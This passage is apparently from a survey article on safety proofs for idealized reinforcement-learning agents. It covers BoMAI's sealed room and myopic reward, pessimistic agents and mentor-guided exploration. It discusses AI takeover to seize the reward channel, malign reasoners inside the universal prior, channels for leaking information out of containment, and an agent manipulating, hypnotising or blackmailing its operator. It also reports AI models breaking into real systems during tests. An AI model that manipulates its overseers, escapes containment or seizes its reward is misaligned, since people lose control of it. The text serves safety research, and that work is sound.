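# Safety proofs for boxed, myopic and pessimistic agents that learn with a universal prior

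## World-models, the universal prior and the problem of manipulation

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, agents choose actions, receive numerical rewards and learn to collect more reward. Between 2019 and 2021, Michael Cohen of Oxford University, Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, and several co-authors designed a family of these agents and proved safety theorems about them. The idealized agents have unlimited computing power and start out assuming almost nothing about their surroundings. Each theorem shows either that such an agent becomes harmless after enough experience or that it probably stays harmless for its whole lifetime.

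No computer could run these agents. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) argue in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* that they are still worth studying, because "future AI" is too informal a notion to analyze, while an exact algorithm allows proofs even if it is impractical. Two dangers motivate the work, and both depend on how the agents form beliefs. An agent that learns how the world works may find that it gets more reward by seizing control of the reward channel than by doing its task. And an agent that treats every possible program as a candidate explanation of the world will consider some programs that contain intelligent reasoners, who may have their own uses for the agent's predictions.

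### Histories, programs and weights

At each time step, the agent takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history, h, is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that uses the history to choose the next action. A world-model, ν, is a program that is given the history and the next action and returns probabilities for the next observation and reward.

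Cohen and his co-authors represent a world-model as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine reads the agent's actions from one tape and random bits from another, calculates on a work tape, and writes observations and rewards onto an output tape that it cannot read back. If the random bits lead it to write a reward of 1 in a third of cases, the world-model gives that reward a probability of one third.

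Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes an environment with finitely many states to which the agent keeps returning. Here a world-model may depend on the entire history, so situations may never recur and a mistake may be permanent. The definition also does not restrict what a world-model computes on its work tape. It could be a table of weather statistics, or it could compute the physics of an entire universe and read a single number from it.

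Programs are finite strings, so one can list them all, and the agent can give each world-model in the list a positive starting weight w(ν), with the weights adding up to 1. Bayes' rule then turns these prior weights into posterior weights:

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / Σ w(ν′) · ν′(h)

Here ν(h) is the probability that ν assigned to the observations and rewards in the history, given the actions the agent took, and the sum runs over the whole class. The formula does not depend on why the agent chose those actions.

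The remaining choice is how to set the starting weights. The universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, gives a program ℓ bits long a weight proportional to 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. A program 100 bits longer than another starts with a weight about 10^30 times smaller, and it can catch up only by predicting better. Its weight relative to the other program's doubles each time it correctly predicts, with certainty, a yes-or-no outcome that the other treats as a coin flip.

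Program length depends on the programming language, or reference machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other using an interpreter of fixed length. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI* that theorists therefore often treat the choice of machine as irrelevant in the limit, but that it may matter in practice. For example, an interpreter a thousand bits long can shift relative weights by a constant factor of 2^1000. The universal prior is also uncomputable, meaning that no algorithm can calculate its predictions exactly.

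### A small update

An example agent has two actions, pressing a lever or leaving it alone, and receives a reward of 0 or 1 at each step. Its class contains three world-models, Coin, Lever and Rest, with programs of one, two and three bits, so their starting weights are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. Under Coin, the reward is a coin flip whatever the agent does. Under Lever, pressing usually gives a reward of 1 and leaving the lever alone usually gives 0. Rest has the same reward probabilities as Lever for pressing, but leaving the lever alone always gives 1. The agent presses three times and receives a reward of 1 each time.

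| World-model | Chance of reward after a press | Chance of reward otherwise | Prior weight | After 1 press | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.1% | 42.6% | 29.2% | 18.6% |
| Lever | 0.9 | 0.1 | 28.6% | 38.3% | 47.2% | 54.3% |
| Rest | 0.9 | 1 | 14.3% | 19.1% | 23.6% | 27.1% |

For the first press, we multiply 4, 2 and 1 by 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 respectively to get 2, 1.8 and 0.9, then divide each result by their sum, 4.7.

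An agent can plan with a mixture of the world-models or with the most probable one. The mixture, written ξ, averages the predictions of all the world-models by posterior weight. After three presses, it gives a 0.83 chance of reward for pressing again and 0.42 for leaving the lever alone. The most probable world-model (also called maximum a posteriori, or MAP) has the largest weight. This was Coin until the second reward arrived and Lever afterwards, which gives chances of 0.9 and 0.1 for the same two actions. Every program retains some influence over the mixture. An agent that plans with the most probable world-model ignores all the others, which makes it easier to prove things about, but it replaces its entire world-model when another gains the largest weight.

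Lever had twice the weight of Rest before the first press and still has twice its weight after the third, because every press multiplies both weights by the same factor. Suppose that Lever is true and the agent presses a hundred times. The odds of Coin against Lever fall to about 10^−16, give or take a few orders of magnitude, while Rest keeps exactly half of Lever's weight, however many times the agent presses. Lever and Rest agree in their on-policy predictions, which concern what follows the actions the agent takes, but disagree off-policy, about what would follow an action it does not take. Evidence about presses cannot resolve that disagreement, so the relative weight of the two world-models depends only on the prior.

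Whether the agent discovers an error depends on whether its world-model predicts too much reward for an action or too little. If Rest had the shorter program, it would have the most weight on the same evidence. The agent would then leave the lever alone, probably get nothing, and drop Rest after missing one reward. The agent tests a false promise by acting on it, but that is little help if nobody can undo the action. An agent that believes a false threat avoids the action and never finds out that the threat was false. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, by Ring and Orseau, describes an agent in this position. Once it gives enough weight to an environment that punishes a certain action, it never tries the action again, and the real environment could change completely without the agent learning of it.

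### The truth must be somewhere in the class

All the safety theorems assume that the model class contains the true world-model μ, whose probabilities match the real environment exactly, and that μ has positive prior weight w(μ). *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) notes that Bayesian agents typically work well only under this condition. The mixture then gives any history at least w(μ) times its true probability, and Solomonoff-style bounds on total prediction error start from this inequality.

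Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove a stronger consequence for sequence prediction. With probability 1, every model either merges with the truth, meaning that its predictions about the whole future of the sequence become arbitrarily accurate, or has its weight go to zero. In the example, Coin's weight goes to zero and Rest merges with the truth, but only about presses. Rest remains wrong about the other action. The assumption therefore guarantees accurate predictions on-policy but not off-policy.

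The assumption is a modest claim about physics, since it requires only that some program with access to random bits reproduce the probabilities of what the agent experiences. But it places an enormous demand on the agent, whose class of models must contain a simulation of the world it lives in. Cohen and colleagues (2019) give this as the reason the boxed agent is intractable. An agent that calculates with the exact universal prior is also uncomputable, so no program in its class describes a world with that agent in it. Genewein and colleagues note this shortcoming and report that a 2025 extension of the theory addresses it by using a class of environments that can contain such agents.

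### AIXI and the reward channel

Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a definition of the best possible reward maximizer for an unknown computable environment. It has the universal prior over all computable environments, and it plans with the mixture. The value of an action a after history h is

V(h, a) = Σ ξ(o, r | h, a) · [ r + max V(h′, a′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next observations o and rewards r, h′ is the history extended by the new step, and the maximum runs over the next action a′. AIXI calculates this forward to the end of its horizon and takes the action with the highest value. Exploration needs no extra rule, because an informative action scores well if the information is likely to raise later reward. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) Hutter presents AIXI as seemingly the first complete theory of a universally optimal rational agent.

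AIXI's optimality is an average over environments, weighted by the prior, so it means little if the prior is bad. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that under some universal priors AIXI never comes to act optimally in every computable environment, as researchers had conjectured it would. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies demonstration software for such agents, includes a stronger theorem. For any computable policy, some universal prior makes each of the policy's actions the only optimal one, as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a small fixed threshold. Such a prior can give heavy weight to world-models in which any departure from the policy ends all future reward. An agent with those beliefs never departs from the policy, so it never collects the evidence against them. This extends the false threat in the lever example to the agent's whole life.

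AIXI has a worse problem when its prior is good. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) consider what AIXI would learn if a person rewarded it by pressing keys on a computer. In one of its world-models, reward depends on which key someone presses. That world-model is true, so it probably comes to dominate the posterior. If some course of action would let AIXI take over the world, remove everyone who might interfere and keep reward at its maximum forever, AIXI would find it and carry it out. This would not require any defect in AIXI's learning or planning, because hijacking the reward is correct behavior for an agent defined as a reward maximizer.

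Ring and Orseau had worked through a simpler version, in which the environment includes a "delusion box" that lets the agent overwrite its own inputs. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the box existing, and let r̄ be the expected reward per step from honest work. Using the box is worth more than P · 1, since it delivers full reward if it exists. Abstaining is worth less than P · r̄ + (1 − P) · 1, where the last term allows full reward if there is no box. So the agent uses the box if P exceeds 1 / (2 − r̄). This threshold is two thirds if honest work yields 0.5 per step, and about 91% if it yields 0.9. Both estimates are biased against using the box, so an actual agent might well switch at a lower P. Ring and Orseau offer this as an argument, not a theorem, and they assume that the agent has already explored enough to suspect that the box is there.

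Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that however carefully a designer gives rewards, no observation can settle what they stand for. When a large reward arrives, the agent may conclude that the operator was pleased with the work or that what counts is the arrival of the reward itself, and every reward ever sent fits both readings. The 2019 paper has a more mechanical example. One world-model outputs the reward that the operator types in, and another outputs the number in the computer's memory. The two make identical predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. Like Lever and Rest, they differ only over an action the agent has never taken, but here the action is arranging for someone to tamper with the memory, and the stakes are much higher.

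### Reasoners inside the programs

In the hijacking problem, the agent believes something true. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a problem with the beliefs themselves in a 2016 online essay, "What does the universal prior actually look like?". The argument is as follows.

1. The data that matter for a decision, such as the images from one particular camera, need a long description even in a program that has the laws of physics right, because the program must also pick out that camera from everything else in the universe.
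2. Some very short programs compute universes with simple laws, and in some of those universes intelligent life evolves and spreads.
3. Some of these civilizations would work out that their universe is a short program, and that someone elsewhere may be making decisions with a prior that favors short programs.
4. They could simulate such decision-makers, predict the data those people see, and write the predictions into places in their own universe that a simple output rule would read.
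5. A program containing a civilization that does this well gains posterior weight like any other good predictor.
6. At a moment of its choosing the civilization could alter a prediction and so steer the decision.

Most of the argument rests on comparing the length of premise 1 with that of premises 2 to 4. Mark Xu estimates these lengths in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a retelling of the argument. The Game of Life, a grid of cells with very simple rules, takes about 4 bytes to specify in a suitable language. A starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might take 8 more, and a rule for reading out one cell at intervals perhaps 2. Xu estimates 10 to 1,000 bytes for a universe with a civilization in it, and a million bytes or more to single out one important decision made by someone using one version of the prior. Both estimates are guesses, and the 8 bytes for intelligent life look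 especially optimistic, but the gap is so large that the comparison would hold even if the estimates were quite far off.

The civilization also has an advantage in the prediction itself. A program that simulates physics and then picks a camera spreads its probability over all the places it could pick. The civilization cares only about places where somebody is using the prior for something important, so it can put all its probability there. Xu guesses that one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favors a given civilization, and that one decision in a thousand is important enough to try to influence. Together, these guesses give the civilization an advantage of 30 to 40 bits.

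A program that predicts honestly and later deceives need not be longer than one that only predicts honestly. Its text can specify just some physics and a starting state, and the plan to deceive can arise later among the program's inhabitants without adding to its length. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different objection, that the universal prior is uncomputable, so reasoners inside a program cannot calculate it or simulate anyone who does. This objection has some force when applied to the ideal agents in the theorems. But anyone who actually used the universal prior to make decisions would have to approximate it, and a civilization inside a program can compute an approximation.

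Cohen himself objects to premise 4, arguing that because the output tape is write-only, nothing the inhabitants observe can reveal which features of their universe end up on it, and they can guess no better than chance. Christiano answers, in the exchange under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, that the honest program also needs a long and arbitrary output rule to read the bits of one camera on Earth, while an advanced civilization can write to many likely channels at once, such as the highest-energy events in its universe or star-sized clumps of matter. Christiano seems to have the better case, because the argument needs only that the civilization be easier to read than the camera, even if Cohen is right about the limits of guessing, as he is. Cohen also doubts that a civilization is the shortest way to get the 30 or 40 bits, since a program might encode the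 same restriction directly with nobody living inside it. Neither side has derived a number, and it is also disputed whether manipulators would still win if the prior penalized programs for using memory or time.

*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* argues that even under a prior that is close to the best possible for prediction, rare errors can be catastrophic for decision-making if an adversary picks when they occur. Off-policy predictions, which concern actions the agent has not yet taken, make this easier for the adversary. A program that makes a false on-policy prediction loses posterior weight as soon as the observation comes in, but one that makes a false off-policy prediction keeps its weight until the agent takes the action, and by then the prediction may already have influenced the agent's decisions.

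AIXI has no protection against either danger. Cohen, Hutter and their co-authors have proposed three designs that they claim have some. The boxed agent of 2019, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), maximizes reward only within the current episode, a fixed number of steps during which it shares a sealed room with its operator. It plans with the most probable world-model, under a prior that multiplies a world-model's weight by a factor b, between 0 and 1, for each memory cell used during an episode. Cohen and colleagues claim that it eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor. They also claim that, as b goes to 0, the probability goes to 1 that from some episode onward its world-model is always benign, meaning that the rewards in it do not depend on outside events caused by that episode's actions. The pessimistic agent of 2020 plans for the worst case among its leading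 world-models and sometimes lets a mentor act instead. Cohen and Hutter claim that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor while consulting the mentor ever more rarely, and that, with enough pessimism, it will with high probability never itself cause an unprecedented event. The imitator, which Cohen announced in February 2021, copies a mentor where its leading models of that mentor agree and asks for help where they do not. The claim is that a manipulative model can at most force a request for help, provided that one of the leading models is accurate and harmless.

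## The sealed room and the single-episode goal

BoMAI and its operator share a room with one door. At each step the agent prints a short text on a screen, and the operator reads it, types a short reply and enters a reward. At the start of each episode, the agent chooses the policy that maximizes expected reward in that episode alone.

Cohen and colleagues include the operator because nobody knows how to program a scorer for a good argument or a promising research agenda. They do not regard the operator as a safety measure. For simple tasks, an automatic scorer could take the operator's place.

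The operator can leave at any time by pressing a button, but this ends the episode before the door opens. The computer fills the remaining steps with empty observations and rewards of 0. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, which locks the door again. A time limit prevents any episode from lasting forever. The computer has no connection to the outside world, and its operating system comes with a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification.

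### Why outside power cannot raise the current reward

Suppose an episode has 100 steps. After 40 of them, the agent finds a message that would persuade the operator to leave the room and build a machine that takes over the world on the agent's behalf. For AIXI, which counts reward up to a distant horizon, this could be an excellent plan. BoMAI would get 0 for each of the remaining 60 steps if the operator left, but a total of 6 over those steps if it carried on with its task and earned an average of 0.1 per step.

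The plan's chance of success does not affect this comparison, unlike in Ring and Orseau's delusion-box example. A takeover that starts with the operator leaving the room earns BoMAI nothing, even if it is certain to succeed.

Cohen and colleagues generalize the argument with a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first directly influences the second. The effects of an action in episode i spread as follows.

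1. The action changes the state of the room, because text appears on the screen and the operator reads it.
2. The state of the room determines the observation and reward for that step, and it carries over into the next step.
3. This continues until the episode ends. The door is closed, so no arrow leads from the room to the outside world.
4. After the last reward of the episode, the operator may leave, and the state of the room can then influence the outside world.
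5. When an operator returns, the outside world influences the room, and through it the observations and rewards of episode i + 1.

An agent has a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from its action to that thing and on to a reward it is trying to maximize. Here a path leads from the action to the outside world, but every path from there leads to rewards in later episodes, which the agent is not trying to maximize. The outside world also affects the current episode through what the operator knew and wanted on arrival, but the agent can no longer change that.

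This makes BoMAI an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis, which Steve Omohundro put forward in 2008. The thesis is that agents with almost any goal are likely to seek power, because power would help them achieve it. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in this setup "properly unambitious". It may still seek power, but only over what is in the room.

The argument depends on both the sealed room and the short horizon. If the agent valued reward in later episodes, its effects on the outside world could influence that reward, and it could again benefit from a takeover. If information could leave the room during an episode, someone outside might act on it and change the rewards in that episode. BoMAI has a short horizon by definition, whereas a neural network would have to acquire one in training.

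The diagram describes the real situation, but it does not by itself make the agent safe, because the agent plans with a world-model that may be wrong. For example, the agent might model its reward as the number stored in the computer, which someone could change after the door opens.

In 2019 Cohen posted an early version of the design on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, and offered prizes for good comments. In the thread, titled *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, one participant asked whether the agent could get around the episode boundary by having an episode repeated. After a low reward early in episode 117, it might arrange for people to run many copies of that episode, most of them with high rewards, hoping to be in one of those. Cohen answered that a world-model reads one string of actions and writes one string of rewards, so episode 117 happens only once in it. When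 pressed, he accepted that some world-model might define reward as whatever a randomly chosen copy of the agent receives. But the operator would have to leave the room before anyone could make the copies. The idea therefore has the same form as tampering with the stored reward, and the choice of prior has to deal with both.

### Building a room that keeps information in

Cohen and colleagues propose a design for the room that they consider elaborate but affordable for a nation or a large company. The operator sits in a glass chamber surrounded, from the inside out, by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum, a second concrete box and a Faraday cage, a conducting enclosure that blocks radio waves. Each layer has an airtight door. The computer is built into the inner wall of the inner concrete box, where the operator can see the screen but cannot take the machine apart.

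The operator types by blocking laser beams that pass through the glass. Another beam is the door button. Blocking it disarms the explosives, lets air into the near-vacuums and unlocks the doors. If the pressure rises in either near-vacuum while the explosives are armed, as it would if the glass broke or someone opened a hole, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation. Cohen and colleagues judge the operator's job to be much less dangerous than a coal miner's or an astronaut's.

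The design relies on three physical assumptions:

1. Information can cross space only through matter waves such as sound, packets of matter, light or gravitational waves.
2. The operator cannot start a nuclear reaction using only a human body and clothes.
3. The operator cannot control the emission of any massive particles that pass through glass.

The assumption about nuclear reactions limits how much energy the operator can release, and therefore how strong a signal can be. This limit matters most for vibrations, because unless the whole apparatus is in orbit, the glass chamber needs a solid support, which can carry them. Very slow vibrations carry too little information before the time limit, and the operator lacks the energy for very fast ones, so the builders need to block only a limited band of frequencies. The part of the support nearest the glass would cancel vibrations by producing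 opposite ones, as noise-cancelling headphones do. The part nearest the concrete would add enough random noise to mask any that remained. Cohen and colleagues leave the details as an engineering problem.

| Possible channel | Obstacle |
|---|---|
| Sound through the air | Two near-vacuums |
| Vibration through the support | Cancellation, then added noise |
| Light and radio | Concrete and the Faraday cage |
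| Air or objects | Airtight layers, pressure sensors and explosives |
| Blocking neutrinos by moving about | A person stops about one neutrino every few years |
| Blocking muons by moving about | Lead on the outer wall |
| Gravitational waves | Far too weak for any known detector |

The goal is to keep the information that escapes during an episode below a chosen number of bits, whereas the causal diagram allows none. The difference is probably harmless, because a leaked signal would help the agent only if something outside responded to it and changed a reward inside the room before the episode ended.

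A participant in the 2019 discussion still would not trust the room with a superintelligent agent. Cohen had suggested that if BoMAI discovered an unknown kind of signal, nobody outside would have a receiver for it. The participant replied that such a signal might move matter even without a receiver, and that a proof of impossibility holds only within a theory of physics, which the agent may understand better than its builders do. Cohen accepted both points but still thought it extremely likely that a person and an isolated computer with a limited energy supply have no other way to send information. If physicists ever found one, the operators would shut BoMAI down or change the room.

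Cohen's estimate seems reasonable, and ordinary mistakes are probably a bigger danger than new physics. Anthropic's "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A vacuum gap is harder to misconfigure than a network, but the three assumptions don't rule out a mistake by the people who build or run the room.

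Owners might also remove the restrictions deliberately, since an agent in constant contact with the world would be more useful. When a participant raised this, Cohen answered that people who expected removal to wipe out humanity would keep the restrictions, and that the temptation to remove them exists anyway and BoMAI does not add to it. His answer helps only if the owners do expect that outcome.

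### What the operator carries out of the room

The room is sealed only while the door is closed, and the operator later leaves with any ideas the agent has given them. The agent has a strong incentive to manipulate the operator, because the operator provides its reward. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, pointed this out in the discussion, and Cohen agreed that the design doesn't guarantee anything about what happens to the operator. Wei Dai put the probability above 90% that, with long enough episodes and answers, hypnosis or something like it would be the best way for the agent to earn reward. Limiting the number and length of answers might reduce the danger.

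Cohen expected manipulation to be difficult compared with most tasks. If it turned out to be easy, the builders could change the setup, for example by dividing the room in two and having a second operator watch the first for signs of hypnosis. The second operator would only be able to end the episode.

Wei Dai worried more about persuasion than hypnosis. The agent might talk the operator into a worldview that calls for generous rewards, or give a series of answers that feel deeply insightful. The operator might then want to spread these ideas. If the ideas were wrong and persuasive enough, they could permanently prevent humanity from working out what is valuable, even though the agent never aimed at any effect outside the room.

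Cohen replied that extreme outcomes are unlikely unless something is optimizing for them. The agent would gain from a devoted operator, but most people with an unusual devotion cannot take over the world, and the agent has no reason to teach the operator how. An idea would have to be extraordinarily contagious and badly wrong to do lasting damage on that scale, and Cohen doubted that even Christianity meets either condition.

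This lowers the probability, but by less than Cohen suggests. The agent selects ideas for their power to convince one person completely, not for their ability to spread. But people tend to pass on what they are completely convinced of, so spreading would be a fairly predictable side effect.

The two also disagreed about whether it is safe to fix manipulation by trial and error. Wei Dai argued that if the builders block each form of manipulation they find and then try again, they give the agent more chances to hit on a catastrophic one. For example, if each new version had an independent 1% chance of doing so, 20 versions would have a combined chance of 18%. Cohen was not persuaded, again because the agent does not aim at catastrophe, and they left the question open. Wei Dai's arithmetic holds for any fixed risk per attempt, so Cohen's position depends on that risk being extremely small.

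The design's original title described it as "benign". Wei Dai objected that the word does not fit an agent that would manipulate its operator's mind if it could. In May 2019, Cohen adopted "unambitious", an alternative from the discussion that followed. Cohen still suspected that the agent would be benign for its whole lifetime, but had proved only that it eventually stops having ambitions outside the room. The paper still uses "benign" as a technical label for world-models.

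### Answers that only look good

Even an operator whose mind is intact can reward only what seems right. Christiano objected that BoMAI would produce answers that look good to a human but may not be good, and that its users would fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers. Cohen and colleagues accept that the agent has an incentive to be convincing, and that being correct helps the agent only as far as the operator can recognize a correct answer. But they argue that a wrong answer is not a catastrophe, so people can learn from it and try again. A cancer researcher could ask for a research proposal, test it outside the room and come back better informed. Or a team of operators could ask for a proposal in one episode and for the best case against it in the next.

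Wei Dai replied that the case against the proposal would also be optimized to sound good, so the operators would need another episode to attack that case, and so on. The number of arguments to check grows exponentially. If every statement has three plausible objections, a dispute ten rounds deep has 59,049 branches at the last round. Cohen conceded this, but expected operators to get better at seeing through bad reasoning than at finding fault with good reasoning. Sound arguments would then become the easiest way to convince them. No one in the discussion offered evidence on this, and the answer probably varies by subject. A researcher can judge an answer much more easily when it can be tested in a laboratory than when the question is how to build a safe superintelligence.

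The idea of setting answers against each other comes from "AI safety via debate", a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Cohen thinks debate is unsafe without a sealed room, because a debater could win by getting the judge to create another agent that seizes power and declares that debater the winner. Wei Dai suggested putting the debate in a room like BoMAI's, so the room may be useful for other designs.

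Cohen's first plan was to reward accuracy directly. After reading the agent's answer, the operator would make a prediction about a randomly chosen question, and the agent's reward would later depend on how accurate the prediction was. This fails with a simple scoring rule. If the questions are about whether various drugs work, the agent can score well by telling the operator to say no every time, because most drugs do not work. Cohen thought a better rule might produce useful information, but did not claim much confidence in the idea and left it out of the paper to keep the design simple.

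The door rule makes outside power worthless to the agent, but it can also make the agent's answers worse by penalizing good advice to leave. In Wei Dai's example, an operator lists some symptoms and asks whether they call for emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, the agent would still say no, because a yes would send the operator out of the room and the agent would lose its reward for the remaining steps. Cohen and colleagues had claimed that BoMAI would carry out whatever task people wanted, but Cohen admitted in reply that the operator must be able to reward the task without leaving. Wei Dai proposed that the operator give a single reward for the whole episode at any time, and Cohen agreed that this reward could end the episode. The agent would then gain nothing by keeping the operator in the room, although it would still choose whichever answer earned the better rating.

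### Threats and gullible operators

Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously than wrong answers. BoMAI could demand high reward and threaten to cause damage outside the room, and since it does not care about the outside world, it would have no reason to call off the threat. They mainly reply that the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, whether or not the operator realizes it, so an operator who receives a threat can make it empty by doing nothing outside. They add that an existential catastrophe is probably not the most credible threat the agent could make.

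The reply works well against an open threat, because an operator who reads one knows not to act on anything from that episode. The threat would also be risky for the agent, since a frightened operator can end the episode and cut off its reward. Because the agent plans for one episode at a time, it has no reason to plant something dangerous in one episode to make a threat credible in the next. The reply is weaker if the operator falls for the threat or unknowingly acts on the agent's words, so it depends on the operator resisting manipulation.

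Another participant in the 2019 discussion argued that the design is safe because the operator is easy to manipulate. The agent then has a simple way to get full reward and no need to try anything harder, such as using its own circuits to influence matter outside the room. On this view, the danger arises when the builders send in someone who is reluctant to give full reward and hard to fool, and Cohen's second operator would make things worse by making escape relatively more attractive.

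Cohen disagreed, arguing that the agent is safe because it has nothing to gain outside, which is true if and only if the room is secure. The participant thought the room was redundant because either the walls or the special goal would be enough alone. But BoMAI does not want outside power because the walls ensure that nothing outside can affect its current reward. Without them, a single-episode agent could still want to interfere with the outside world before the episode ended.

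Cohen acknowledged, however, that the participant would have a point if the room leaked, because an agent with a gullible operator would have less reason to look for the leak. This would be weak protection, since a reward maximizer prefers a 99.99% chance of full reward to a 99.98% chance, and it might find controlling the outside world more reliable than manipulating a gullible person. A gullible operator would also defeat the purpose of the agent because, as one participant noted, BoMAI will not solve any problem that is harder than manipulating its operator.

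## Learning from a human mentor without dangerous exploration

The sealed room removes BoMAI's reason to seek power outside, but only when it chooses actions to gain reward. An agent that starts out knowing almost nothing also has to explore, or take actions to find out what they do. While exploring, it might print a message that persuades the operator to build a dangerous machine simply because it has never printed that message before, and losing the remaining reward would not deter it. BoMAI therefore never explores by itself. A human mentor, separate from the operator, chooses the exploratory actions.

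### Why a fully curious agent destroys itself

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proposed a strong and a weak standard for agents that must learn everything. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a class, its expected reward approaches the highest that any policy could achieve from the same position. For weak asymptotic optimality, the gap only has to shrink to zero on average over time. Both standards are fairly lenient about past mistakes, since an agent at the bottom of an inescapable pit counts as optimal because no policy would do better there.

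*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduces an agent called Inq that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment if its planning horizon is bounded. The more Inq expects exploration to reduce its uncertainty about which environment it is in, the more likely it is to explore.

The same three researchers, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), then proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause the event or lose access to it. Losing access means that the agent eventually stops getting recognizable opportunities to cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. The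 researchers call the second outcome incapacitation, since a capable agent in the real world normally has many ways to destroy itself.

The proof can be told with a red button that the agent could press every day.

1. Suppose the agent presses the button three times and then never again.
2. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one until the fourth press, and gives the maximum reward forever after it.
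3. The agent's experience is the same in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both.
4. In the imagined environment the best policy is to press, and an agent that never does so falls short by a fixed margin every day. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal there.
5. The same argument works for any number of presses, so the agent must press the button infinitely often. It also works for any computable plan of any fixed length, in any recognizable situation that keeps recurring.
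6. If each attempt at some plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%, and this chance goes to zero as the attempts continue.

Step 4 assumes that the real environment never permanently offers near-maximal reward, because otherwise the margin could vanish. Cohen and colleagues note that the known asymptotically optimal agents try everything even if this assumption fails. They prove a similar theorem under the weak standard for opportunities that recur at a positive long-run frequency. One of them wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough up would make it possible to fly. They never tested the idea, but it bothered them that they could not rule it out. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen gives the example of an agent that has to try killing everyone to check whether this is a cheat code.

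The theorem does not specify when the disaster happens, and it applies only to agents with a guarantee for every computable environment. AIXI has no such guarantee and may stop exploring. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. A Bayesian agent assigns a 50% probability to the second action never giving a reward and 25% to it giving 1 from the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start and keeping to it if it gives 1 has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will ever give a reward drops to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent sticks with the first action.

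Cohen and colleagues rightly consider this behavior reasonable, but it leaves the agent with no guarantee of doing well. A mentor provides a lower standard that an agent can meet without trying everything.

### When the mentor takes over

At the start of each episode, BoMAI decides at random whether the mentor will control the whole episode. The probability of this is

p = min(1, η · IG)

where IG is the information that BoMAI expects to gain from a mentor-led episode and η is a positive constant that the designers choose. The pessimistic agent has a different rule for calling its mentor.

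BoMAI has beliefs about the mentor as well as about the world. It starts with a prior over the policies that the mentor might be following, and updates these weights only after episodes that the mentor controls. The weight of a pair, consisting of a world-model ν and a mentor policy π, is the product of their separate weights. The expected information gain is

IG = Σ P(e) · Σ w(ν, π | h, e) · log [ w(ν, π | h, e) / w(ν, π | h) ]

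The outer sum runs over every possible episode e, weighted by the probability P(e) that BoMAI's mixture gives it under the mentor's control. The inner sum runs over all pairs and is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the new weights to the old, which measures how far the beliefs would move.

In the lever example, suppose only Lever and Rest remain, with weights of two thirds and one third. Suppose also that an episode lasts one step and BoMAI knows the mentor will leave the lever alone. The probability of reward is 0.1 under Lever and 1 under Rest.

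| Outcome | Probability | New weight of Lever | New weight of Rest | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.4 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0.77 bits |
| No reward | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.58 bits |

The average gain is 0.66 bits, so BoMAI calls the mentor with probability 0.33 if η is 0.5, and always if η is 2. If BoMAI knew that the mentor would press, the expected gain would be zero, because Lever and Rest make the same predictions about presses. If it thought the mentor was equally likely to always press or never press, the expected gain would be 1.33 bits, including 1 bit from learning which kind of mentor it has.

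*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that an agent that instead explores by seeking surprise gets distracted by noise. Every flip of a fair coin produces one bit of surprise, but no information for an agent that already knows the coin is fair. An agent that explores at random on a fixed schedule can miss rare opportunities. If it explores at step t with probability 1/t, and an opportunity appears only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, it will explore on average only one of those opportunities in its entire life.

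### The four theorems

Cohen and colleagues prove four theorems, all of which assume that the true world-model μ and the mentor's true policy have positive prior weight and that the prior has finite entropy.

1. **Limited exploration.** The expected sum of the squared exploration probabilities, over all episodes, is finite.
2. **Prediction on the mentor's policy.** With probability 1, the most probable world-model's predictions of what would happen in an episode under the mentor's control converge to the true probabilities.
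3. **Prediction on the agent's policy.** The same is true of its predictions for an episode in which BoMAI follows its own plan.
4. **Human-level intelligence.** With probability 1, BoMAI's expected reward per episode eventually stays above the mentor's minus any margin, however small.

The limited exploration theorem comes with an explicit bound:

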